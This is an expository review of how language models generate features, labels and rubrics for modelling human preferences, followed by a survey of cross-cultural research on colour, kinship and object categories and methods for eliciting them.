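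The weights come from the choices themselves. Calderon and colleagues collected questions from eight domains, and they split each domain's weights into two parts:

weights in domain d = b + s_d

Here the weights in b apply in every domain, and s_d adjusts them for domain d. If a concept has a weight of 0.2 in b and 0.1 in s_d, scoring one step higher on it raises an answer's chance of winning from 0.50 to about 0.57. The fitting procedure also penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

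Gemini's categories continue to affect the result well after Gemini names them. When Gemini judges a concept irrelevant to a question, the person's choice between the two answers cannot change that concept's weight. Merging has an effect similar to that of the broadening step in FLEX.

To test the scoring, Calderon and colleagues had six people annotate 400 concepts each and compared the results with Gemini's. This comparison measures whether people and Gemini agree about which letter is more "personal" once somebody has supplied the word. Another test comes closer to checking the concepts themselves. Language models that judge pairs of answers changed their verdict in 10% to 30% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Reminding the judges of the concepts that mattered most to people settled these inconsistent cases and raised agreement with human choices by up to 10%, so the concepts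 do capture something about what people want. But the judges are language models too, so a name such as "clarity" only had to make sense to another model.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for deciding which feature names to keep. GPT-4o compares each text with five others picked at random and proposes five yes/no features that set it apart. The procedure clusters similar features, keeps one from each cluster, and drops any that are true of fewer than 5% of the texts. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, then predicts the original texts from lists of their features, and the procedure repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves the predictions.

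Preference models built on these features did at least as well as models built on features written by experts. But a feature can help reconstruct a text without mattering to anyone. Telling Llama that a text is a condolence letter helps it predict most of the sentences, while telling it that the letter recalls a shared memory helps with one or two. If only 3% of the letters recall such a memory, the 5% rule removes that feature before people's choices can show whether it matters to them.

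### Labelling what a statistical procedure finds

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, keep the language model out of the search and use it only to describe the results. They start from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair of answers A and B, they subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns 32 directions from which it can approximately rebuild all these differences, using about four directions for each pair:

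e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂, with about four of the z's different from zero

The directions d are the same for the whole dataset, and each feature z measures how far a particular pair differs along one direction. At this stage, the features have no names.

GPT-5 reads five pairs with a large value of one z and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers. GPT-5-mini then takes 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. If its marks correlate significantly with z, the description stays. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, adjusting for the difference in length:

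P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the noisy-choice formula, α is a constant, and β and γ are weights.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets of human feedback. They measured prediction with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The 32 features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model reached 0.766. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement available from the embeddings. Since 0.67 divided by 0.84 is roughly 0.80, about a fifth of what the reward model could use seems to have been lost before the autoencoder ran. The search is only as impartial as the embeddings, which came from an OpenAI model, because a distinction that this model does not record cannot become a direction.

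Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote explanations of why they preferred an answer. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active for the same pair of answers, and 60.4% matched at least one, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Discovered features are rarely compared with reasons in people's own words, and here they did fairly well. Many of the roughly 40% of explanations that matched no active feature were too brief or vague to match anything.

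Language models can also limit the categories when they write the answers that people choose between. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, no analysis can find a preference for traditional views. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM, a dataset built with 21 different models, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The answers in Community Alignment differ more in topic and content. They came from a single model told to write four candidates with "diverse values", so that model's interpretation of the phrase determined which values people could express a preference about.

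### When the pattern is real and the label misleads

The best example from the same dataset is a direction labelled as emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options. Answers with this feature were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Someone who read only the label could conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, even though 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

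The statistics and the label were both accurate, since people in this dataset did reject those answers and the answers did emphasise sustainability. But the label covered both eco-friendly advice that someone had asked for and eco-friendly advice that nobody wanted, and only the unwanted kind appeared often enough to determine the weight. A developer who trusted the label would expect the same people to reject sustainability advice even when they asked how to cut their household's emissions.

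The method's design probably contributed. Movva and colleagues left the users' questions out of the embeddings because including them did not improve prediction. Whether an answer is irrelevant depends on the question, so a procedure that has only the answers will more easily find topics that tend to be irrelevant than irrelevance itself.

The check on labels wouldn't catch the problem. If nearly all the eco-friendly advice in the data is unwanted, GPT-5-mini's marks will correlate with z whether people are rejecting the topic or the irrelevance. A label can also pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, given 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. At that level it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in z, though individual labels may do much better. Movva and colleagues themselves treat the descriptions as incomplete and recommend reading examples with a range of values.

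These labels matter because developers can act on them. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, people strongly preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals. Movva and colleagues confirmed that the refusal feature picked out proper refusals of toxic requests, then reversed 1,000 of the votes against them. A reward model's score on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% when it was trained on the edited data. If the researchers had reversed votes against "sustainability" without checking what that feature picked out, they would have trained the model to favour irrelevant advice.

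### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric for text is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write the resulting reward as

f(P, R) = w₁g₁(P, R) + w₂g₂(P, R) + … + wₘgₘ(P, R)

where P is the question, R is the answer, and each g is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. This is the earlier reward formula with yes/no features. In training, a chatbot writes several answers to a question, a second model checks each one against the criteria, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

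A language model often sets the weights as well. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system in which the model labels each criterion critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 or 1 points. People's choices then have no fixed role. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a compromise in which a model writes criteria by contrasting chosen and rejected answers, and a filter discards rubrics that disagree with the recorded choices. This lets people's choices rule out criteria, but people still can't propose their own.

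*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. A woman writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for a good reply as part of OpenAI's HealthBench dataset. A reply earns points for advising her to arrange a transfer with the staff, and for suggesting practical measures such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. It loses points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself.

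Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria for the same question. They cover urgent transfer and warning signs, but they put the practical measures into one merged category, "home management of complications", although the physicians valued some of those measures and penalised others.

The list also gives negative points to five criteria, all of which describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. Read literally, these criteria penalise an answer for doing the right thing. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met every criterion would score zero. Qwen's other rubrics may have had similar problems. Physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under them and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics, where 1 means earning every available point and no penalties. A rubric can therefore be bad because its points have the wrong sign, rather than because its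 categories are foreign.

### How model-written rubrics compare with experts'

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on rubrics, brings together three findings about rubrics written by models. Replacing them with human-written rubrics raised accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. Rubrics are consistent within a model but differ between models. Poor rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench test from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. The original papers support all three findings, with qualifications.

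The 1,147 comparisons come from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. Nine expert annotators, including domain practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields, wrote criteria for each task without seeing the answers. A language model then had to pick the better of two answers, using no rubric, its own rubric, or the experts':

| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
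|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The experts' rubrics were better by 22 to 28 percentage points across the seven models tested, so the survey's "27%" also refers to percentage points. Newer models narrowed the gap only a little. Writing more rubrics didn't help either, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with thirty-two. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the experts' criteria.

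Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons that models find hard. In some, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. In others, judge models had already made several reasoning errors. The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions.

One of their cases shows how a category can reverse a verdict. A user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted an answer that pointed out the missing rate and requested it. The model's rubric checked whether the arithmetic was valid at the assumed rate, so it favoured a calculation at an invented 3% over a request for the rate. "Valid arithmetic" is a good category, but it covers both calculations that use the user's numbers and calculations that use invented ones.

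Human judges had the same trouble when they had to use a model's criteria. On 100 of the comparisons, they picked the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. The judges could presumably notice a missing interest rate, but they had to judge by a list that didn't mention it.

Depending on the method, generated rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' list. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because the experts usually wrote four to six criteria, while some methods wrote about fifteen. A list of fifteen that matched five expert criteria once each would have a "hallucination rate" of 67% even if the other ten were sensible. The share of expert criteria that the rubrics missed is more informative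 here, because the reward cannot represent a feature that the rubric omits.

*Learning to judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had models write their own criteria and then apply them, and found the results "consistent within models but fragmented across them". GPT-4o's criteria carried over to other models better than Llama's did. If a list of criteria followed from the task alone, it should not matter much which model wrote it, so this result is some of the plainest evidence that the categories come partly from the model.

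Using criteria on which several models agree is not a sure remedy, since the models may agree because they were given the same list, whether or not it is a good one. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found that giving judge models the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement.

The fall on JudgeBench, which Shen and colleagues report, occurred only when GPT-4o wrote the rubric from the question alone:

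| Rubric GPT-4o used | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

JudgeBench consists of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so it provides little evidence about anyone's values. PPE is more relevant because it contains choices by chatbot users. On PPE, using a rubric written after seeing sample answers was still slightly worse than using none, and only the refined rubrics helped.

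### How far generation has improved

The refinement method of Shen and colleagues starts from eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, a step that FLEX lacks. The method also removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to correlated criteria, because two versions of one criterion would otherwise count double.

Its other filter is more questionable. It discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Rubricon uses a version of this test, which calculates an "edge" for each criterion c:

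edge(c) = share of the stronger model's answers that meet c − share of the weaker model's answers that meet c

Rubricon deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. This removes criteria that favour worse responses, at least where the stronger model really is better. But suppose a grieving family wants a letter that sounds as though a neighbour wrote it. If 60% of the weaker model's plain letters meet this criterion and 40% of the stronger model's polished ones do, the edge is −0.20 and Rubricon deletes the criterion. The models' writing habits would then limit which human preferences the rubric can include.

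Tkachenko and colleagues also look for missing criteria. They have a model write an answer that meets every criterion so far, ask a separate reviewer what it still lacks, and turn the reviewer's complaints into new criteria. Using GPT-5.1, they compared how Rubricon's rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked eight answers to the same question. The average correlation was 0.428, against 0.393 for the best earlier method, from Shen and colleagues. On the RubricBench comparisons, Rubricon's scores matched the human choice 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs with clearly different scores, which is still far below what models achieve with the experts' rubrics.

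Dhole and Agichtein's simpler system takes each new health question, finds similar questions for which physicians have already written rubrics, and shows these to Qwen3-14B as examples. The share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%. The correlation between scores under its rubrics and under the physicians' rose from 0.426 to 0.545, though some of this may come from fewer sign errors. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.466. These correlations compare answers to different questions, so they aren't comparable with Rubricon's. The improvement came from borrowing the physicians' categories, which suggests that a list from the people concerned is the most useful thing to give a model. The borrowed criteria also overlapped more, so some considerations counted several times.

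The most recent test, and the one closest to how training uses rubrics, comes from Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each answer, as lightly as possible, to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. Then they checked the edited answers against the physicians' rubric:

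Q = (net number of physicians' criteria newly met) / (number the original answer had failed)

When Qwen3.8-27B had written the rubric, Q was zero, so satisfying its criteria brought the answers no closer to the physicians' standard. With Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the gain was small but statistically significant. But when the researchers had answers edited to fail the generated criteria, scores on the physicians' rubric dropped substantially. This asymmetry makes sense if any reasonable rubric will catch many of the ways to ruin an answer, while improving a good answer requires the particular thing it lacks. All the rubrics had middling results on the usual measures, such as similarity of wording and correlation of scores, so those measures did not reveal the difference.

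Tkachenko and colleagues' training results look more encouraging. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Rubricon's rubrics, and its score under physicians' criteria rose by 20.5%. But Rubricon had access to example answers written by physicians, and a small model has more obvious faults to correct than GPT-5.6-Terra does. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

### Experts' categories and cultural ones

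All these studies of rubric quality compare models with experts or with choices pooled across many people. None compares the categories of different cultures, and Rubricon's tests were only in English. For RubricBench, two people independently wrote criteria for each task, and a senior reviewer kept those they agreed on and removed any that seemed subjective. This process would have hidden most cultural differences even if the annotators had come from very different places.

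Experts' rubrics are also an imperfect record of their judgement, since even people who know what they want may find it hard to put into a list. The physicians' own answers scored well below full marks on the physicians' rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) identifies nine kinds of failure from critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Chen and colleagues cite a legal benchmark in which rankings based on rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 with the correct quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for rankings based on pairwise comparisons.

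These results suggest that a model's list of criteria often omits things that knowledgeable people consider essential, and that the omissions vary by model. It is therefore a mistake to treat such a list as a neutral description of the task. But the results don't show that the list is Western, American, or typical of English speakers. A model may also omit a criterion because it lacks the knowledge or generates the list too hastily. For example, Qwen3-14B might correctly explain what to do about a slipped umbilical cord if asked, which would mean that it has the category but did not list it.

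To find a cultural difference, researchers would have to ask midwives in several countries the question about the rural health post and keep their rubrics separate. They could then see whose criteria the model most often leaves out.

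## How people divide colours, relatives and objects, and how to measure it

An auditor who wants to tell whether a model's list of criteria is foreign to midwives in a particular country first has to know how those midwives group things. Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have studied for decades how people group things, often using colours, relatives and household objects, because a researcher can refer to the same thing in every language, such as a numbered colour chip or a mother's brother. Languages differ a lot in what they name. It is much less clear that their speakers differ in what they can distinguish or what they consider similar, so vocabulary alone is a poor guide to people's categories.

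### Colour terms around the world

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour terms from the same eleven categories and acquire the terms in roughly this order: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (McCarthy, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists the criteria for a basic term. It can't be a compound such as "light blue", a shade of another colour (lavender is a kind of purple) or a word used for only a few things, like "blond". Speakers must also know it and agree about its use.

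The original evidence for universals in colour naming was weak. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, acknowledge that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialised societies. Most were represented by a single speaker, and every speaker lived around San Francisco and knew English. Researchers had also judged by eye whether the terms clustered, though people tend to see clusters even in random dots.

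The World Color Survey was meant to fix this. Its fieldworkers visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 people per language, and looked for people who spoke nothing else. Each person named 330 colour chips, one at a time. Kay and Regier then reduced each term to the chip nearest the middle of the range it covered, and measured how far apart the terms of different languages were:

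D = the sum, over every term and every other language, of the distance from that term to the nearest term in that language

A low D means that languages tend to put their terms in the same places. To find out what D would be by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's terms around the colour wheel by a random amount, which keeps the spacing within a language but destroys any match between languages. They did this 1,000 times, and D was always higher than in the real data.

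The shared tendency is real but not very large. Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009) report in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* that the rotated data were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real data, so real terms are only about 12% closer together than they would be by chance. Kay and Regier also looked at the 11 chips on which the English basic terms centre. On average, 153 of the survey's individual speakers had a term centred on each of these chips, compared with 61 for each of the other 319. That is two and a half times as many per chip, but the 11 chips together account for only about 8% of the total.

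Baronchelli and colleagues showed that eyesight could explain the tendency. They simulated isolated populations whose members invented colour terms by playing naming games. Some populations had the human eye's uneven sensitivity to differences in wavelength, and others had an even sensitivity. Colour terms were about 1.14 times as dispersed in the populations with even sensitivity, almost exactly the ratio in the real survey, though the simulated speakers had started with no colour concepts. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi later found in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) that a population's own history could make it differ greatly from the common pattern. An auditor therefore can't work out one community's colour terms from the world average.

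Many of the differences between languages arise because one language uses a single term for things that another names separately. Most languages in the survey have one term for both green and blue, and almost all include pink in red and orange in yellow. A decorating robot with colour features taken from a language that has one term for green and blue could not represent an English speaker's preference for blue walls over green ones.

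Other differences are harder to describe as mergers. Some researchers interpret colour terms in Hanunóo, spoken in the Philippines, and Zuni, spoken in New Mexico, as partly about dryness or freshness. In *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, Levinson uses a language of Papua New Guinea to dispute the assumption that every language treats colour as a single domain and names all of it. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many of the colour chips they were shown and agreed little about most of the others. The familiar categories did appear in an early form in patterns across the whole community. But a researcher who asks for the colour of 330 chips in a row has already chosen colour as the property to ask about.

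The choice of starting list causes a similar problem in larger studies. McCarthy and colleagues looked up translations of English colour words in 2,491 languages and dialects, then translated the results back into English. They scored how basic each colour is by combining 14 measures, such as word length and how abstract people consider a word. The scores separated Berlin and Kay's eleven colours from the rest almost perfectly and roughly reproduced their sequence. But every search began with an English word, so a category that English lacks could turn up only as an odd back-translation, as when words for green came back as "unripe". The strict criteria also give the strange result that Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, has no basic colour terms, because it forms even "black" and "white" with a suffix that means colour.

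### Whether colour words change what people see

Vocabulary would be a better guide to people's colour categories if people with different words also saw colours differently. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Berinmo has no boundary between blue and green, but has one between *nol* (roughly green) and *wor* (roughly yellow). In *Color categories are not universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) found that English and Berinmo speakers were better at telling colours apart across a category boundary only when their own language had that boundary.

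In many of these experiments, a person sees a colour briefly and then has to pick it out of a pair from memory. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (the hypothesis is that language affects thought) explains the results as a kind of educated guessing. Someone who only vaguely remembers a shade uses its category to fill in what they don't remember, so language affects their choice most when their memory is least certain. This explanation doesn't require anyone to see the colours differently.

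*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) reports a test that hardly involved memory. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker). Participants saw three blue squares, which stayed on the screen until they pressed a key to show which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if the bottom squares fell on different sides of the *goluboy*/*siniy* boundary and 1,288 if they fell on the same side. Silently rehearsing a string of digits removed this speed advantage, but remembering a spatial pattern did not, which suggests that the participants were using the words as they looked. English speakers showed no advantage in any condition.

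The effect has not held up well. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the earlier study's tasks with 15 of the 20 original blues and more trials for each pair. Russian speakers were no faster across the boundary between the two blues, although they were faster across the one between light blue and green. Martinovic and colleagues point out that the earlier study had only four trials per pair. Dark shades are also harder to tell apart on a light background, and the Russian speakers in that study were slower overall, so a few slow responses to dark pairs could have produced the difference. In the new study, Russian speakers moved their boundary towards whichever shades they had seen more often, which would be surprising if the categories were firm. But many of the participants were students in Scotland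 who spoke three languages, and people who speak only Russian might give different results.

The colour boundaries measured in the 2007 study are more relevant to preferences than the reaction times. Winawer and colleagues asked everyone to divide the 20 blues in two, the Russian speakers into *goluboy* and *siniy* and the English speakers into "light blue" and "dark blue". The average boundary was 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers. English speakers could draw the same line when asked, but they don't have to draw it every time they mention something blue. A test that waits for people to mention the distinction would therefore probably show a difference between the groups, which would disappear if the test supplied the distinction.

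### What "uncle" merges

Kinship terms are easier to compare than colours because every relative has an exact description. Hallam, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology*, list four kinds of blood relative that English speakers call "uncle": the mother's elder brother, her younger brother, the father's elder brother and his younger brother. Myene, a language of Gabon, has a separate word for each. "Uncle" also covers men who marry a parent's sister. In other languages, a single term may cover men from several generations but only one side of the family. Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, recounts that the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan began studying kinship after hearing a man on a Nebraska reservation describe a small boy as "uncle".

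Some families' customs might require a couple to visit the mother's brothers before a wedding but not the father's. A planning assistant with the single feature "uncle" would have to send the couple to all of them or none, much as a robot with the feature "electronics" has to treat the phone and the laptop the same way.

Languages group relatives in many ways, but these are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Kemp and Regier, whose work Levinson describes, examined 487 kinship systems covering 56 relatives, who could in principle be grouped in about 10⁵⁵ ways. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles* (2012), they argue that a good system has to be simple but still let a listener work out who is meant, and that real systems come close to the best possible compromise. They measured complexity by the number of rules needed to define all the terms,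 and informativeness by how uncertain a listener remains about who is meant.

Suppose people mention the four kinds of blood uncle equally often. A single word for all four leaves the listener with four equally likely men, a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Using one word for each side of the family cuts the loss to 1 bit, and Myene's four words cut it to zero, but speakers then have more terms to learn. How often people mention each relative also matters. If 70% of mentions are of the mother's elder brother and 10% are of each of the others, the single word loses only 1.36 bits, because the listener can usually guess which uncle is meant.

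Kemp and Regier assumed that people everywhere need to mention the same relatives equally often. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, instead estimated these needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases like "my mother" in large collections of text. Because "my brother" could refer to an elder or a younger brother, they split its count equally. Their estimate of how often English speakers need to mention each relative therefore depends partly on the distinctions that English makes. On their measure, any naming system is optimal if listeners interpret it perfectly, so optimality is not evidence that languages evolved to be efficient.

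Levinson raises a different objection to the original result. Many existing kinship systems may descend from a few ancestors, in which case their similarity would be partly inherited. Social organisation matters too. One major type of kinship system tends to occur in societies whose clans trace descent through women, and its mirror image in societies whose clans trace descent through men.

Hallam and colleagues describe each of 1,229 kinship systems with a formula much like the reward formula. Two relatives are similar to the extent that they share features, and each feature has a weight:

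similarity of x and y = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + w₆f₆(x, y)

Each f is 1 if the relatives share that feature, −1 if they differ, and 0 if it doesn't apply. A program then finds the weights that best predict which relatives have the same or similar-sounding words. Generation matters in every language. Its median weight is 0.59, compared with 0.10 for gender. In English, generation has the largest weight, followed by whether the person is a direct ancestor or descendant, and then gender. Relative age, side of the family and the speaker's own gender get a weight of zero.

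Those zeros describe only English vocabulary. English speakers still care which brother is older, for example when parents go out and leave the elder one in charge.

### Containers with different names

Research on ordinary objects gives the main reason not to infer people's concepts from their words. Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed 60 containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish. The researchers collected names for the containers and had people sort them by physical similarity, use and overall similarity. Speakers of the three languages grouped the containers quite differently by name, and a category in one language didn't always fit inside a category in another. Yet the groups agreed closely in how they sorted the same objects.

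Furniture shows why this matters for preferences. English separates seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Chinese separates hard seats (*yizi*) from padded ones. A padded armchair therefore goes with the dining chairs in English and with the sofa in Chinese. But a speaker of either language can want to keep the cat off padded furniture. An auditor who looked only at the names would wrongly predict that an English speaker with this preference treats the armchair like a dining chair.

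This is partly because names have histories. A new kind of container may get its name from the one it replaced, or from what its manufacturer printed on it, and people keep using that name without thinking the container is especially similar to others with the same name. Similarity judgements don't have to follow these conventions.

The sorting results have limits too. Malt and colleagues told people which kind of similarity to consider, which probably made the groups look more alike than if everyone had chosen their own. Their participants also used many of the same industrial products. A particular preference may depend on a sorting that matches none of the three. For example, someone who sorts containers for recycling cares about the material, and may put a jar and a bottle in the same bin regardless of shape.

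### Whether the monkey goes with the panda

Other researchers have looked for cultural differences in the kind of relationship people use to group things. In a triad test, a person sees three items, such as a monkey, a panda and a banana, and says which two go together. Pairing the monkey with the panda is taxonomic, because both are animals, while pairing the monkey with the banana is relational (or thematic), because monkeys eat bananas.

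Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave such tests to European Americans and to Chinese people who also spoke English. The Chinese participants grouped things more by relationship and less by category than the European Americans did, whichever language the test was in. Those from mainland China and Taiwan also gave more relational answers in Chinese than in English. Ji and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference between the groups to culture and a smaller part to language.

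How far this generalises is uncertain. Saalbach and Imai compared Chinese and German speakers on a range of tasks involving taxonomic relations, thematic relations and Chinese classifiers, words which sort nouns into classes and must go between a number and a noun. The two groups organised their concepts in broadly similar ways, and any differences depended on the task. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues (2014) gave triads such as train, bus and tracks to more than a thousand Han Chinese students. Students from rice-growing provinces gave more relational answers than those from wheat-growing ones, so a figure for "the Chinese" depends on where in China researchers recruit.

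A triad result is easy to overinterpret. Someone who pairs the monkey with the banana still knows that pandas are animals. The question doesn't say what the pairing is for, so people have to choose a basis themselves, and the test records the one that comes to mind first. Steven Pinker, quoted by Winawer and colleagues, made this objection to similar tests with colours. He imagined participants wondering how to pick two chips, and settling on the two with the same name because that seemed as good a reason as any.

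A difference in first choices is weak evidence of a difference in values, because people group the same things differently for different tasks. A zookeeper from any country will group the monkey with the banana when planning meals and with the panda when planning vet visits. First choices still matter in value learning, since a system that proposes features may stop at the first plausible one.

### Comparing word meanings across 41 languages

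Triads and sorting tasks cover a few dozen items at most. Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages using text instead of participants. They used embeddings of single words, which are close together if the words occur in similar contexts. For each meaning, they checked whether its neighbours in one language were translations of its neighbours in another. For example, if "chair" is close to "table" and "sit" in one language and its meaning aligns with that of its translation, the translation should be close to the words for "table" and "sit" in the other language.

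Words for numbers, quantities and relatives matched best across languages. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages matched more closely if they were related, or if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures. That pattern is hard to explain if words simply label divisions that everyone finds in nature.

Kinship is among the best-matched domains, even though languages divide up uncles very differently. This is possible because the method compares a word's neighbours, not the exact set of things it refers to. A word that means only "mother's brother" will still occur near much the same words as "uncle", such as those for aunts, cousins and weddings. Two words can therefore score highly even if one merges relatives that the other separates, and even if the difference matters a great deal to the family. The method also starts from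 meanings that have a recorded translation, which leaves out many distinctions that one language makes and another lacks. It is better suited to finding domains that need a closer look than to establishing how a group categorises things.

### Lists, names, piles and triads

For a closer look, researchers have four standard procedures. They differ mainly in how much of the answer the researcher supplies:

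| Procedure | What the researcher supplies | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing | A topic, such as "things to keep coffee away from" | Which items and categories people mention unprompted |
| Naming | Objects or pictures | Where a language's terms begin and end |
| Pile sorting | Objects, pictures or cards | Which things people put together, named or not |
| Triads | Three items at a time | Which relationship people prefer when several are available |

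Free listing is a production test, so it comes closest to what a system needs when it has to propose features. A common score combines how many people mention an item with how early they mention it. If a list has L items, the item in position r scores (L − r + 1)/L, so in a list of ten the first item scores 1 and the last 0.1. An item scores zero for anyone who doesn't mention it, and its salience is its average score across everyone. People seldom mention a roof when asked what they want from a hotel, even though they want one, so low salience doesn't mean that people lack the category or don't care about it.

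In a naming task, sorting the answers into categories is often the difficult part. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. They used a dictionary to sort the answers into a single set of categories. About 66% of the answers for green shades counted as green, compared with 46% for red and 39% for yellow, so they concluded that green is the most stable category. But their dictionary gave a separate category to words such as the Russian *salatovyy*, a lettuce green, which made up another 12% of the answers for green shades. Counting these as green would raise its share to 77%. The study also can't show much about differences between languages, because 71% of the answers were in Russian and only 6% in Kazakh.

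An auditor can avoid some of this by keeping the original words and having speakers of the language decide which ones mean the same thing. If their groupings change the result, the auditor should report both versions.

Pile sorting needs no words and gathers a lot of information quickly. Thirty cards make 435 pairs, and a single sort shows whether the person put each pair together. The share of people who put a pair together is a measure of its similarity. However, each card can go in only one pile, as was also the case when GPT-4o sorted objects for GIFT. Asking people to sort the cards again in a different way, and to explain the piles each time, makes it easier to find groupings that the first sort missed.

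Triads take longer. Nine objects make 84 possible triads, though a well-chosen set of 12 includes every pair exactly once. But triads let a researcher set two particular groupings against each other. If the researcher shows the laptop's owner the laptop, the phone and the bowl, the owner has to choose whether to pair the laptop with the phone or the bowl.

For both sorting and triads, the instruction should state the purpose. People could answer "Which two go together?" by shape, use or where the things belong in the house. "Which two would you be most upset to see covered in coffee?" is closer to what the robot has to learn. The auditor should then ask for the reason, since someone who leaves out the laptop may just believe it is waterproof.

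### Testing whether a group shares one scheme

Even if every individual answers carefully, the auditor can't assume that the group has a single scheme, and this would be a poor assumption for the Hadza. The cultural consensus model, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, tests this assumption using only people's answers. It is meant for questions to which a community might have its own correct answers, such as whether a couple must visit a given relative before their wedding, and not for personal matters like the father's bowl.

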